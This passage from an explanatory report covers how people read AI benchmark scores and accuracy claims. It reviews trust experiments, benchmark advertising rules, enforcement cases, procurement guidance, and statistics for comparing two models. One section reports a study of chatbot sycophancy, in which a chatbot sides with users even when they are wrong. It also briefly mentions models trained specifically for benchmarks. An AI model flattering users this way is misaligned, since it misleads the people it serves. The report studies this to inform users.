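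This could happen even if people ignored the system, because people who do better than chance will agree more often with a more accurate system if their mistakes are unrelated to its mistakes. For example, someone who gets 60% of the faces right on their own would agree with the 90% system on 58% of the faces (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) and with the 60% system on 52%. That is a simpler explanation than people recognising a good system from its answers, whatever the label, though they might be able to do that too.

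The clearer finding is that people made little use of accurate information. Participants who were truthfully told that the system was right 90% of the time got only 65% of the faces right. They would have done much better by accepting every answer. People can make worse decisions by ignoring a score that applies to their task, although misusing a score usually means relying on it too much.

In all three experiments, participants could look at the system's answers one at a time and compare them with their own judgement. A buyer drawing up a shortlist often has only the score, so its presentation could matter more.

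### When details make people more trusting

Good documentation contains sources, explanations and measures of uncertainty. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested all three on AI-written search results, with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers to nine questions about topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. The text of each answer was the same for everyone, and only the presentation differed.

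Adding references made people trust the answers more, by about the same amount whether the references were valid, broken or made up. People who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on each task, but on average this extra attention didn't make them more sceptical of the bad references.

Similarly, a benchmark with a 30-field card, a long reference list and a section on validity may look more trustworthy than one without them, even if the validity section describes no real evidence. Details about the experts who labelled the images reassured the managers in the US radiology department until the tools performed worse than they expected.

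Li and Aral used Google's own explanation of its AI search results, which covers advantages and disadvantages but also claims that using high-quality web pages significantly reduces false answers. The explanation had no effect on average, but people who had never used generative AI trusted the answers more after reading it. This is a concern for interpretation statements too, because the least experienced readers may be the most easily reassured by a developer's account of its own work.

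To show uncertainty, the researchers highlighted passages where the model had low confidence in orange. For some participants, they also highlighted high-confidence passages in green. Both versions lowered trust, but orange alone lowered it more. Nobody saw green alone, so it's unclear whether signs of high confidence reduce trust by themselves. People who saw highlighting also clicked less and spent less time on the answers, although a warning is supposed to encourage careful reading.

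Readers of benchmark results could react to confidence intervals in the same way. Participants in the study by Sadeghi and colleagues asked leaderboards to add them, which would help careful readers avoid choosing a model because of a tiny lead. Less careful readers might conclude that a benchmark with confidence intervals is less reliable than one whose developer left them out.

These results concern trust in search answers, and Li and Aral didn't measure whether participants could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The participants were also members of the public who weren't making a purchasing decision. The finding about references is probably the most applicable to benchmarks, because judging whether a source supports a claim is at least as hard for someone reading about a benchmark as for someone reading a search answer.

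### Warnings that lower trust

Researchers have tested warnings about AI systems more directly than warnings about benchmarks. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users even when the users are wrong. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side.

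The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the conversation, which stated either that the chatbot was an AI, or that it might also agree with them when they were wrong, or that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being as well. The first banner had no detectable effect on anything. The table shows the effects of the other two, compared with no label:

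| Outcome | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Each number is a standardised effect, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of the answers. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small. Only the effects in the first four rows are statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence, and may therefore give a false sense of protection.

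The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than this suggests. The effect on people's belief that they were in the right (−0.09) is only slightly smaller than the effect on trust in the chatbot's performance (−0.11). Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect that mattered. The confidence intervals for the two warnings' effects on that belief extend to −0.19 and −0.20, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible. The contrast is better supported for willingness to repair the conflict, where the effects were close to zero.

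Interpretation statements might work better than these warnings, because it's easier to accept that a test contains too few questions than that you're wrong in an argument with your partner. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which fact-checkers' labels made people less likely to believe and share false content, and they point out that flattery may be harder to discount because it concerns people's view of themselves. But a manager who has spent months promoting a product may not be neutral about its score either.

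One explanation the researchers give for the weak effects is that people don't feel a general warning applies to them. If that's right, the warning "benchmarks have limitations" would have very little effect on a hospital that plans to offer patients a chatbot, while "no patients took part in this test" might have more. The experiment didn't compare general and specific warnings, so this is still a guess.

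Researchers should do more than ask readers whether a statement made them more cautious, because a reader can sincerely answer yes and still choose the same product they would have chosen without it.

### A label that changed people's choice of model

One experiment did measure which model people chose. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered 365 employed people in the UK a choice between two fictional language models, one rated five stars out of five for performance and the other three. Roughly half the participants saw only the stars. The others also saw an energy label graded A to G, on which the five-star model got an F and the three-star model a B.

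Only 4.7% of those who saw just the stars chose the three-star model, compared with 39.3% of those who saw the energy label. The label had a stronger effect on people who cared more about the environment.

This is good evidence that a small addition to a score can change a decision, at least in a simple online task. But an energy label gives people a reason to prefer the other model, whereas a caveat about interpretation only weakens the reason to prefer the leader. Suppose an official choosing between models that scored 88% and 86% reads that the difference may be due to chance. With no other information, it still makes sense to pick the first, since it's slightly more likely to be better. The caveat matters only if the official also has a reason to prefer the second model, such as its lower cost or better results on real letters.

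A statement might therefore have worked even if it changed nobody's choice between two models in an experiment like this. It could lead people to ask for a trial or spend more time on other evidence, but researchers would see this only if they offered those options.

The conditions were also unusually favourable to the label. It was next to the stars, so participants could hardly miss it, and they already knew the format from household appliances. They used the model for only a few minutes and didn't pay for it, so they lost little by giving up two stars. A hospital might be less willing to accept lower performance.

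Both models were secretly GPT-4o mini, but people in the energy-label group who had chosen the three-star version were less satisfied with it and rated its quality lower. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people experience what they expect. That's plausible, but participants chose their own model, and those who gave up stars for the environment may have been more critical to begin with. Assigning the versions at random would show which explanation is right.

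If expectations do have this effect, public scores could influence product teams' own informal tests, which many teams say they trust more than the scores. A team that knows which model leads the ranking may be more impressed by its answers. Hiding the models' names during the test would prevent this.

### What a direct test would involve

A researcher could combine the strengths of these experiments in one study of benchmark documentation. Participants would read about several AI systems and their benchmark scores, then decide whether to approve one for a task, reject them all or ask for more evidence. The researcher would randomly assign participants to see the scores alone, with a general disclaimer, or with a specific interpretation statement. The benchmark would fit the task for only half of the participants. The statement works if it reduces approvals more when the benchmark doesn't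 fit the task than when it does.

Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose 60% of people misuse the score when they see it alone, and a statement prevents a tenth of those misuses, as in the invented chain of managers. Misuse would fall to 54%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need nearly 1,100 people in each group. If they made sure that everyone read the statement, misuse would fall to about 50% under the same assumptions, and around 350 people per group would be enough. That version would not test whether buyers ever find the statement.

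Researchers can easily recruit several hundred members of the public online, but not several hundred procurement officers. They could therefore use the public to find out which wording people understand best, then test that wording on a smaller group of professionals. These tests would teach them little about how committed budgets or persuasive suppliers affect decisions. To study those influences, they would need to follow real purchases, for example by including interpretation statements in a random half of the information packs that a purchasing body sends to hospitals.

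## Can rules, contracts or law make people respect a stated interpretation?

An interpretation statement can only help people who see it, and buyers often come across a score in an advertisement not written by the benchmark's developers. Some benchmark organisations therefore restrict how companies quote benchmark results, and US authorities have acted against sellers of AI products over accuracy figures. These measures have stopped particular claims, but there is little evidence that they reduce misuse in general.

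### Why warnings get left out

The supplier of a medical chatbot gains from advertising a test score of 95%, and loses if it adds that people using similar models did much worse. Without lying, it can leave out that caveat or phrase it so that few readers understand it, as Meta did with the "experimental" version of Llama 4.

The developer of an ordinary public benchmark can do little to make people respect its stated interpretation. Anyone can download MMLU, run it and publish the result without asking permission. A university group that objects to how an advertisement uses its benchmark can complain in public, but it has no contract with the company and probably no budget for lawyers. Benchmark developers have more influence if they control something that companies want, such as a trademarked name, a secret set of questions or a place on an official list of results.

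### Benchmarks with rules on advertising

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) is a non-profit organisation that publishes tests of how fast database systems process transactions. It has had rules on advertising for many years and calls the current version a fair use policy (TPC, 2024). The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which tests processors and other computing components, has similar rules, which it last updated in May 2026.

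MLCommons has written rules for two AI benchmarks. The *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* cover MLPerf, which measures how fast hardware and software can train or run AI models. The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* cover MLCommons' safety benchmark for chatbots.

| Rules | Who is expected to follow them | What a quoted result needs | Possible penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPC | Members and companies that submit results. The TPC only asks others to comply | A date, a link to the official result and enough context for a non-expert to check the claim | Fine, press release, expulsion |
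| SPEC | Anyone who quotes results in public | The source, the date of retrieval and the basis of any comparison | Loss of the software licence, among others |
| MLPerf | Anyone who uses the name | The version, the system tested and a label if MLCommons hasn't verified the result | Removal within three business days, public statement, ban on submitting results |
| AILuminate | Anyone who uses the name | An official grade, with the version, language, system and date of retrieval | None listed in the guidelines |

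SPEC writes its fair use rules into a contract. Under its licence (SPEC, 2023), anyone who downloads the test software agrees to follow them when reporting results, even after the licence ends. If a user breaks the agreement and doesn't fix the problem within 30 days, SPEC can withdraw the licence. But a journalist or reseller who repeats a number may never have downloaded the software or agreed to its licence. In a separate disclaimer, SPEC warns that results from other sources are in circulation and that it can't guarantee they follow its rules.

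Most of these rules protect the accuracy of quotations and the fairness of comparisons. They do much less to ensure that a score suits the buyer's purpose, so an advertisement can comply with every rule and still be of no use to the buyer. In one of SPEC's examples, a company claims the best performance among systems with Art Deco paint. A competitor might call this basis for comparison irrelevant or silly, but that alone wouldn't violate SPEC's rules.

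Organisations that keep the official results can also penalise companies for how they obtained a score. According to TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*, SPEC invalidated more than 2,600 results for Intel's Xeon processors because of concerns that Intel's compiler, the software that turns code into instructions for the processor, had been tuned to a particular part of the test. Training a model specifically for a benchmark creates a similar problem. But when anyone can download a benchmark, there is no official list from which its developer can remove such a score.

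### A safety grade without its warning

AILuminate has both an interpretation statement and enforceable rules, but the two are poorly connected. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a page of official results, says that a good result doesn't mean a model is safe, only that the test hasn't identified critical weaknesses. It also says that experts wrote all the prompts, so none came from real users. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* tells stakeholders not to rely solely on the benchmark when they assess safety.

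A company that advertises its AILuminate grade doesn't have to repeat any of this. It has to include a footnote with the retrieval date and a trademark notice. A supplier could therefore announce that its chatbot "achieved a top-level grade of 'Very Good'" without telling a hospital manager who reads the announcement that the grade doesn't prove the chatbot is safe.

The manager may also not realise that "Very Good" is a relative grade. It means that the chatbot gave fewer than half as many unacceptable responses as a reference system, which MLCommons based on two of the safest small open models it tested. If the reference system responded unacceptably to 4% of prompts, a chatbot with a rate of 1.9% would be "Very Good". Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold, which is a rate below 0.1%.

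MLCommons does require companies to make clear and correct statements, and it forbids them from suggesting that it endorses their products. A supplier that called its chatbot "certified safe by MLCommons" would almost certainly break these rules, but one that only left out the warning probably wouldn't.

Adding one sentence to the compulsory footnote would be an easy improvement. But MLCommons may have to be careful about how much it demands, because companies can opt out. The results page lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit their results. If companies had to print an unflattering warning whenever they quoted a grade, more of them might do the same.

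### The fine against Oracle

On 27 August 2009, Oracle began running an advertisement in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist* claiming "Sun + Oracle is Faster". Oracle was buying Sun Microsystems, and the advertisement compared an unspecified system from the two companies with IBM's published result on TPC-C, a database test. Oracle promised to announce its own result on 14 October. According to TPC's *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation* (2009), Oracle had no official result when the advertisement appeared, so nobody could check the claim.

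*Oracle fined $11,500 over misleading ads* (Williams, iTnews, 2009) reports that IBM complained. The TPC announced its decision on 29 September, about a month after the advertisement first ran. It fined Oracle $10,000, according to eWeek's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad* (2009). Oracle also had to make sure the advertisement didn't run again and remove the content of the related website (Williams, 2009).

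Several circumstances made this possible. As a TPC member, Oracle had agreed to follow the organisation's policies. IBM had the expertise to recognise the problem and a commercial reason to report it. The violation was also easy to prove, since the TPC only had to check its own list to see that Oracle's result was missing. It didn't have to decide whether a fast TPC-C result means that a bank's or retailer's database will run quickly, which is what most customers would want to know.

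AI benchmarks usually lack the first and third of these advantages. Model developers do watch their competitors, but a company can quote an MMLU score without joining anything. And someone has to judge whether the evidence supports a claim such as "ready for government offices."

The fine can hardly have mattered to Oracle. Under the TPC's current policies, the fine for a major violation is between $500 and $2,000, or up to $10,000 for a member with another major fair use violation in the previous four years. Bad publicity is probably the greater threat. When deciding how serious a violation is, the TPC considers how many people saw the claim, how prominent it was and how far it departed from the facts. It gives the example of two companies that both advertise an estimate of 40,000 transactions per minute before testing. Both break the rules, but if one system later reaches 41,000 and the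 other only 35,000, the second company has done more harm.

Oracle kept making bold claims about speed. In April 2012, after another challenge from IBM, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body recommended that Oracle drop certain price and performance claims (Taft, *Oracle Rapped for Misleading Advertising*, 2012). That November, the same body reviewed an advertisement offering customers $10 million if Oracle's server wasn't five times faster than IBM's (National Advertising Division, *NAD Determines Oracle Acted Properly in Discontinuing Performance Claim*, 2012). In March 2013, an appeal panel ruled on a claim of "20x Faster" (National Advertising Review Board, *NARB Finds Oracle Took Necessary Action in Discontinuing Comparative Performance Claims*, 2013).

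These later claims may not have involved TPC tests, so they don't show that Oracle broke the same rules again. Oracle may have become more careful about using the TPC's name while making its other claims as before, in which case the fine protected the benchmark more than it protected customers.

A later dispute took longer to surface. In June 2020, Nvidia published results for a data-analysis test and claimed to have beaten the previous record by a factor of 37 on one version. Customers had seven months to read that claim before the TPC accused Nvidia of altering the test and failing to submit official results. Nvidia denied any wrongdoing but said it was working with the TPC to submit official results, according to BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021).

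### Accuracy claims in court and out of it

Consumer protection law applies to sellers whether or not they have joined a benchmark organisation. The case that comes closest to interpretation statements is the Texas Attorney General's settlement with Pieces Technologies, announced in September 2024. Pieces sold a system that used generative AI to summarise patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it.

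Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Attorney General alleged that its accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law and said it had represented the rate accurately. No court decided who was right, and Pieces didn't have to pay a penalty.

The advertised rate would have been very hard to establish. If reviewers checked 300,000 summaries and found no severe errors, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. At five minutes per summary, this would take one person about 12 years. The rate also depends on what counts as severe. A nurse might consider an omitted allergy a severe error, but it would not count as a hallucination under a definition that covers only invented facts.

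Under the settlement, which lasts five years, Pieces has to define any metric or benchmark that it uses in marketing and explain how it calculated the result. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor and keep its claims consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also give customers documentation about:

- what the product is for and what training staff need
- the type of data and models used to train it
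- its known limitations, including risks to patients
- misuses that could lead to inaccurate output or harm.

This amounts to a legally enforceable interpretation statement, written by a product's seller instead of a benchmark's developer. It binds only one company. A hospital can still ignore the documentation, and the settlement doesn't require anyone to check whether staff understand it.

In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged a simpler claim, Workado's advertisement that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent tests on general-purpose content found an accuracy of 53%, barely better than a coin toss. The FTC alleged that the model had been trained to classify academic writing, while customers used it on all kinds of text. Someone who relied on the 98% figure would have wrongly assumed that their own documents were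 like those the tool was built for.

The FTC's final order of August 2025 forbids Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires it to notify customers. In a separate case in December 2024, the FTC objected to IntelliVision's claim that its facial recognition software was free of gender and racial bias. Both companies settled, so these cases don't establish how much evidence a court would demand.

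Consumer law is easiest to enforce against false or unsupported claims. A supplier that truthfully writes "88% on MMLU" beside a picture of a government office is much safer, even if the picture leads officials to think that the model can draft letters. Regulators can also act against misleading implications, but they would have to show what the advertisement implied. The law also applies to the seller, not the buyer, so a ministry that reads too much into an accurately reported score hasn't broken it.

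### Guidance that nobody has to follow

Government guidance could set a common standard for reporting results. NIST's main attempt is NIST AI 800-2, a draft released in January 2026 and aimed mainly at technical staff who run evaluations. NIST describes adoption as voluntary. The draft's last part covers statistical analysis, sharing details and data, and "qualified claims", meaning claims that include their limits. The consultation closed on 31 March. NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version, though it has continued to publish other drafts, including *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* in November 2026.

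Two responses to the consultation differ more about what the draft leaves out than about its value. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs argue that accuracy is not enough to judge reliability. Suppose two models get the same score because each handles 70 out of 100 test letters correctly. The first always fails on the same 30, which all concern appeals, so an office could leave appeals to its staff. The second fails on a different 30 each time, so a clerk has to check every letter.

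The Princeton researchers want evaluators to state that a single run can't establish reliable performance, and that a more accurate model isn't necessarily more reliable. They also want claims to distinguish systems that assist people from those that work alone, which would bring the guidance close to addressing intended use. An accuracy of 90% may be enough when a clerk reads each letter before it goes out, but not when the system sends letters automatically.

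The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil-society groups are more concerned with the start of the evaluation process. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes applying the draft guidance to language models that recommend homes, to check whether they steered buyers towards different areas because of race. NFHA found that the most important decisions were what to measure and why. An evaluator could follow every instruction on reporting and still miss discrimination if the chosen benchmark didn't test for it.

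The groups ask NIST to require civil rights testing in fields such as housing, lending and health care, and to recommend what an organisation should do when an evaluation reveals harm. Both additions are sensible, but a requirement in a voluntary document has little force unless a law, an agency or a contract makes compliance compulsory.

International guidance barely covers how to interpret results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science states in its July 2026 best-practice document that interpretation is out of scope. This is understandable, because the document is for outside evaluators who use existing tests and may not know what a customer plans to do with the results, but it leaves buyers without guidance they need. The document still advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, partly because this limits the claims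 they can make afterwards.

The document also refers to a stricter standard, the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity, which means that results hold outside the test conditions. Signing the code is voluntary, and the chapter concerns the most advanced models and their most serious risks. It doesn't cover questions such as whether a hospital can use a model to write discharge letters.

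NIST has more control over its own testing programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which it launched in July 2026. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST warned people not to overinterpret early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks. Participation is voluntary, but anyone who submits a model must accept the programme's requirements. NIST could use these requirements to regulate how participants advertise their results, much as SPEC uses its licence.

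### What public buyers have to ask for

Procurement rules can influence the person reading the score as well as the company quoting it, but the strictest US federal rules cover how agencies use AI, not how they buy it. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. AI is high-impact if agencies use its output as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency that can't inspect a supplier's model has to test it another way, such as by sending it queries and studying the answers.

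A public benchmark score alone would rarely meet this requirement. OMB's companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, tells agencies to seek contract terms that let them monitor and evaluate a system's performance. Another memorandum, M-26-04 from December 2025, directs agencies buying language models to obtain documents such as model cards. These often contain benchmark scores, but a supplier can provide a model card without explaining what its scores don't show. Agencies can also waive the testing requirement in some circumstances, and none of the three memoranda applies to a private hospital.

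The UK leaves more to individual buyers. PPN 017, a 2025 procurement policy note, suggests questions that public bodies can ask about suppliers' use of AI, including whether they used it to write their bids, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for evaluation evidence. A department can require a trial on its own documents and count the result in its award criteria, but it could also accept a marketing brochure as evidence.

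The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to respect a stated interpretation. Providers of high-risk systems must supply instructions for use that declare accuracy levels, accuracy metrics and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. Organisations that deploy these systems must follow the instructions. If a provider states that its system for assessing benefit claims was tested only on adults, an agency that used it for children's claims could be breaking the law.

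The duties cover complete AI systems, though, not benchmarks. A tool that only helps to draft routine letters would probably not count as high-risk. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of them by up to 16 months. Buyers therefore can't assume that suppliers already provide this information. The Commission has also published model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI, but these bind a supplier only if the buyer puts them in the contract.

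### Has any of this reduced misuse?

Enforcement can remove a claim. Oracle had to withdraw its advertisement, and Workado can't repeat its 98% figure without evidence. It's much harder to tell whether enforcement made other companies more careful or helped buyers make better decisions.

The number of fines is weak evidence of whether companies obey the TPC's rules. Before the Oracle case, the TPC had last fined a company in 2005, when Microsoft paid $5,000 for unsupported claims about its database software, according to Slashdot's *Oracle Fined For Benchmark Claims* (2009). The TPC's administrator said that only a fairly serious violation leads to a fine. The four-year gap could mean that members obeyed the rules, that nobody reported violations, or that the TPC dealt with them quietly.

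Researchers could get better evidence by collecting several hundred press releases that quote MLPerf and several hundred that quote a benchmark without rules, then checking how many name the version, give a date and compare like with like. Companies that quote MLPerf often sell to engineers, who may demand more detail anyway, so comparing press releases from before and after a benchmark introduced its rules would be more convincing.

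Even this would measure only whether sellers comply. To learn about readers, researchers would have to test whether people decide differently when AILuminate's warning appears beside the grade.

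## What can a buyer do before relying on a score?

Buyers can't count on rules or regulators to catch every misleading score, but they can check whether a score supports the decision they have to make. A sensible order is:

1. Write down the decision.
2. State what must be true for the score to inform it.
3. Compare the benchmark's questions and users with the buyer's own.
4. Check how uncertain the score is.
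5. Test the candidates on local cases.
6. Run a pilot with real users.
7. Set a condition for stopping.

The easiest steps come first, so a buyer can discard an unsuitable score before putting much work into it. The list combines advice from several sources, none of which tested whether following it helps buyers choose better systems.

### The decision and its assumptions

Suppose a water company receives 10,000 customer emails a month and wants a language model to forward each one to the right department. It is choosing between two models, Basic and Plus, which scored 82% and 84% on a public benchmark of 500 customer-service emails. Plus costs 1,500 euros more a month, and each misdirected email costs the company about 5 euros in staff time.

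The company writes down three options: buy Basic, buy Plus, or let staff keep sorting the emails. The third is easy to forget when a supplier presents two scores side by side. If staff misdirect 10% of emails and Basic misdirects 18%, Basic would cause 800 more mistakes a month. These would cost 4,000 euros, so Basic would be worth buying only if it saved more than that in sorting time, which a comparison with Plus can't show.

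The company then lists what it would be assuming if it relied on the scores:

- The benchmark's emails are like its own.
- The gap between the models isn't due to chance.
- The supplier is selling the versions that earned the scores.
- A misdirected email really does cost about 5 euros.

NIST's draft method for evaluating AI systems, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also begins with the organisation's objectives. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The organisation designs its own assessment from "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to whatever it wants to measure. For the water company, one block might be how accurately the system forwards emails, and one event might be a trial on old emails. The consultant Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*,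 lists the framework's four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate.

NIST deliberately doesn't prescribe tests that every system must pass. This suits a water company and a hospital equally well, but it also lets an organisation complete all four stages using a test it knows its preferred product will pass. Marks suggests asking "What didn't we test?" before relying on any result. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026. It illustrates the method with an example assessment, which shows how to use the method but not whether it improves decisions.

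### Are the questions like the buyer's own?

Someone at the company should compare a sample of the benchmark's emails with a sample of the company's own. Suppose 100 of the 500 benchmark emails are about bills. Basic gets 90 of these right and Plus gets 84. On the other 400, Basic gets 320 right and Plus gets 336, so Plus leads overall by 84% to 82%. If 60% of the water company's emails are about bills, Basic's expected accuracy there is 86% (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 80%) and Plus's is still 84%. Basic is now ahead, although 100 billing emails are too few to be sure of this.

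*BenchBrowser* can speed up this comparison. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the tool searches about 70,000 questions from more than 20 collections of benchmarks. A language model writes example questions for the task, the tool looks for similar ones in the database, and a model then removes those that are clearly off topic. A search takes about five seconds.

The results can reveal gaps that aren't apparent from a benchmark's name. When the researchers searched for tasks about writing a function in Python, 87% of the questions the tool found were relevant, compared with only 10% for the programming language Go. A company that works in Go could conclude that a high "coding" score may be weak evidence of how well a model would do on its own work.

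To check the tool, ten specialists in language technology made 4,260 judgements of whether its results were relevant. A relevant question scored 1 point and a partly relevant one 0.5. The average was 0.70 for new tasks that practitioners had suggested and 0.58 for tasks that already had a dedicated benchmark. The language model that graded the same results for the second group gave them an average of 0.88. The specialists often disagreed with each other, mostly about whether a question was fully or partly relevant.

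None of the study's participants was choosing a product, so the study is evidence that the tool finds related questions, but not that it helps buyers. A question on the right topic can also fail to test the skill a buyer needs. Some models that did best on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism came almost last on related questions that asked them to complete a passage. A buyer should therefore check the questions' format as well as their subject.

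Banks can start from a map that someone else has made. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, assigned 452 public benchmarks to 41 general work activities, such as processing information, and linked these activities to 38 areas of banking. The resulting profiles cover 288 models. A score of 50 in an area is average, and 60 is one standard deviation better. Each benchmark's influence depends on a weight:

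weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination is how well the benchmark separates the best recent models, coverage is the share of recent models with a score on it, and recency is how new those models are. Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the weight is their product, so a benchmark with 0.9 for discrimination, 0.2 for coverage and 0.3 for recency gets a weight of 0.054. This removes saturated tests automatically, but it also gives a low weight to a specialised compliance test that few developers have run, which may be the one a bank needs most.

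Hudson compared four ways of weighting the benchmarks and found that they ranked models in nearly the same order, with correlations above 0.90. The rankings therefore depend little on the weighting, but all four versions use the same map, parts of which are crude. Trade banking and wholesale trading both depend on a single activity, analysing data or information, so a model always gets the same score in both. The area called "Product Specific Fulfillment" depends entirely on "Assisting and Caring for Others", whose benchmarks include HealthBench. Only 24 of the 41 activities have any public benchmark.

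The profiles also count a win by 0.1 points the same as a win by 20. Hudson describes them as a screening tool, not a certificate for deployment, which seems right. A bank could use them to find models worth testing, as long as it checks which benchmarks a score is based on.

### Is 84% really better than 82%?

If the water company treats the two scores as independent samples, the standard error of the gap is

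√(0.82 × 0.18 / 500 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 500)

or about 2.4 percentage points. The gap is 2 points, with a 95% interval from about −2.7 to 6.7, so Basic may be the better model.

But the samples aren't independent, because both models answered the same 500 questions. Some emails are hard for any model, and a benchmark with many of them lowers both scores without changing the gap much. A paired comparison takes this into account by looking at the questions that only one of the two models got right. If d is the share of such questions, g is the gap and n is the number of questions, the standard error is

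√((d − g²) / n)

The scores are 82% and 84% in every row of this table, but the interval depends on how often the models' results differ:

| Only Basic right | Only Plus right | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| About 66 (unrelated errors) | About 76 | −2.7 to 6.7 points |
| 30 | 40 | −1.3 to 5.3 points |
| 6 | 16 | 0.2 to 3.8 points |

Plus's lead is statistically significant only in the last row. The company can't tell from the two percentages which row applies, so it should ask for the results on each question. If it can't get them, a rule of thumb may help. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the paired gap is about the same as that of a single model's score. For Basic and Plus, this gives an interval close to the one in the middle row.

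Running each question several times and averaging the results can narrow the interval further, because models often give different answers to the same question. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, a gap has to be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and 8 in a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging can reduce the gap needed to 2 to 4 points.

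Averaging removes the luck in a model's answers but not the luck in which questions the developer chose. This is why NIST AI 800-3, the February 2026 report on statistical models, separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Suppose Basic and Plus each give the same answer every time they see the same email. Their benchmark accuracy is then certain, and Plus gets ten more of these 500 emails right. Their generalized accuracy, on the wider set of emails that the 500 represent, is still uncertain because Basic might have done better on a different 500.

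NIST tried several ways of calculating both kinds of accuracy, using results from 22 models on three benchmarks. The usual standard error formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. A generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability, gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. But it requires more assumptions, so a buyer without a statistician is probably better off with the usual formula or a paired comparison.

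The water company needs generalized accuracy, because it will never receive the benchmark's 500 emails. But even generalized accuracy applies only to emails similar to those in the benchmark. If the benchmark's emails are in English and about parcels, a narrow interval doesn't show how well either model sorts German complaints about water meters.

Comparing more models also raises the chance of finding a false difference, a problem that *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) addresses. Six models make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the 15 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false "significant" difference at the 5% level would be 54%. The tests overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it's still far above 5%. Software can make the necessary corrections. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for this kind of analysis,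 comes with the warning that a 2-point gap is often within the noise even on a few thousand questions.

### Is the difference worth paying for?

Suppose Plus really is 2 points better and this carries over to the water company's emails. Out of 10,000 emails a month, Plus would misdirect 200 fewer than Basic. At 5 euros per mistake, this saves 1,000 euros, so Plus isn't worth an extra 1,500. The company would break even if each mistake cost 7.50 euros or if the gap were 3 points.

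This calculation can matter more than the statistics. The water company could spend weeks establishing that Plus is better and still be right to buy Basic. But if it had started with the unpaired interval, Plus could have meant anything from a loss of about 1,300 euros a month to a saving of about 3,300, before the extra fee. That uncertainty matters because the break-even point of 3 points lies well inside the interval.

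The answer changes quickly when mistakes cost more. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) call the amount a user would pay to avoid one mistake the "price of error", and suggest that it probably exceeds $100 for medical notes. At 100 euros per mistake, Plus would save 20,000 euros a month. On difficult mathematics questions, they found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were the better choice when a mistake cost more than one cent, if waiting cost nothing. When waiting cost $10 a minute, a mistake had to cost about $10 for reasoning models to be the better choice.

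They conclude that organisations automating meaningful work should usually use the most powerful model available. This is good advice when the stronger model makes far fewer mistakes or costs only slightly more per task. Plus meets neither condition, because it costs an extra 15 cents per email and prevents one mistake in every 50 emails.

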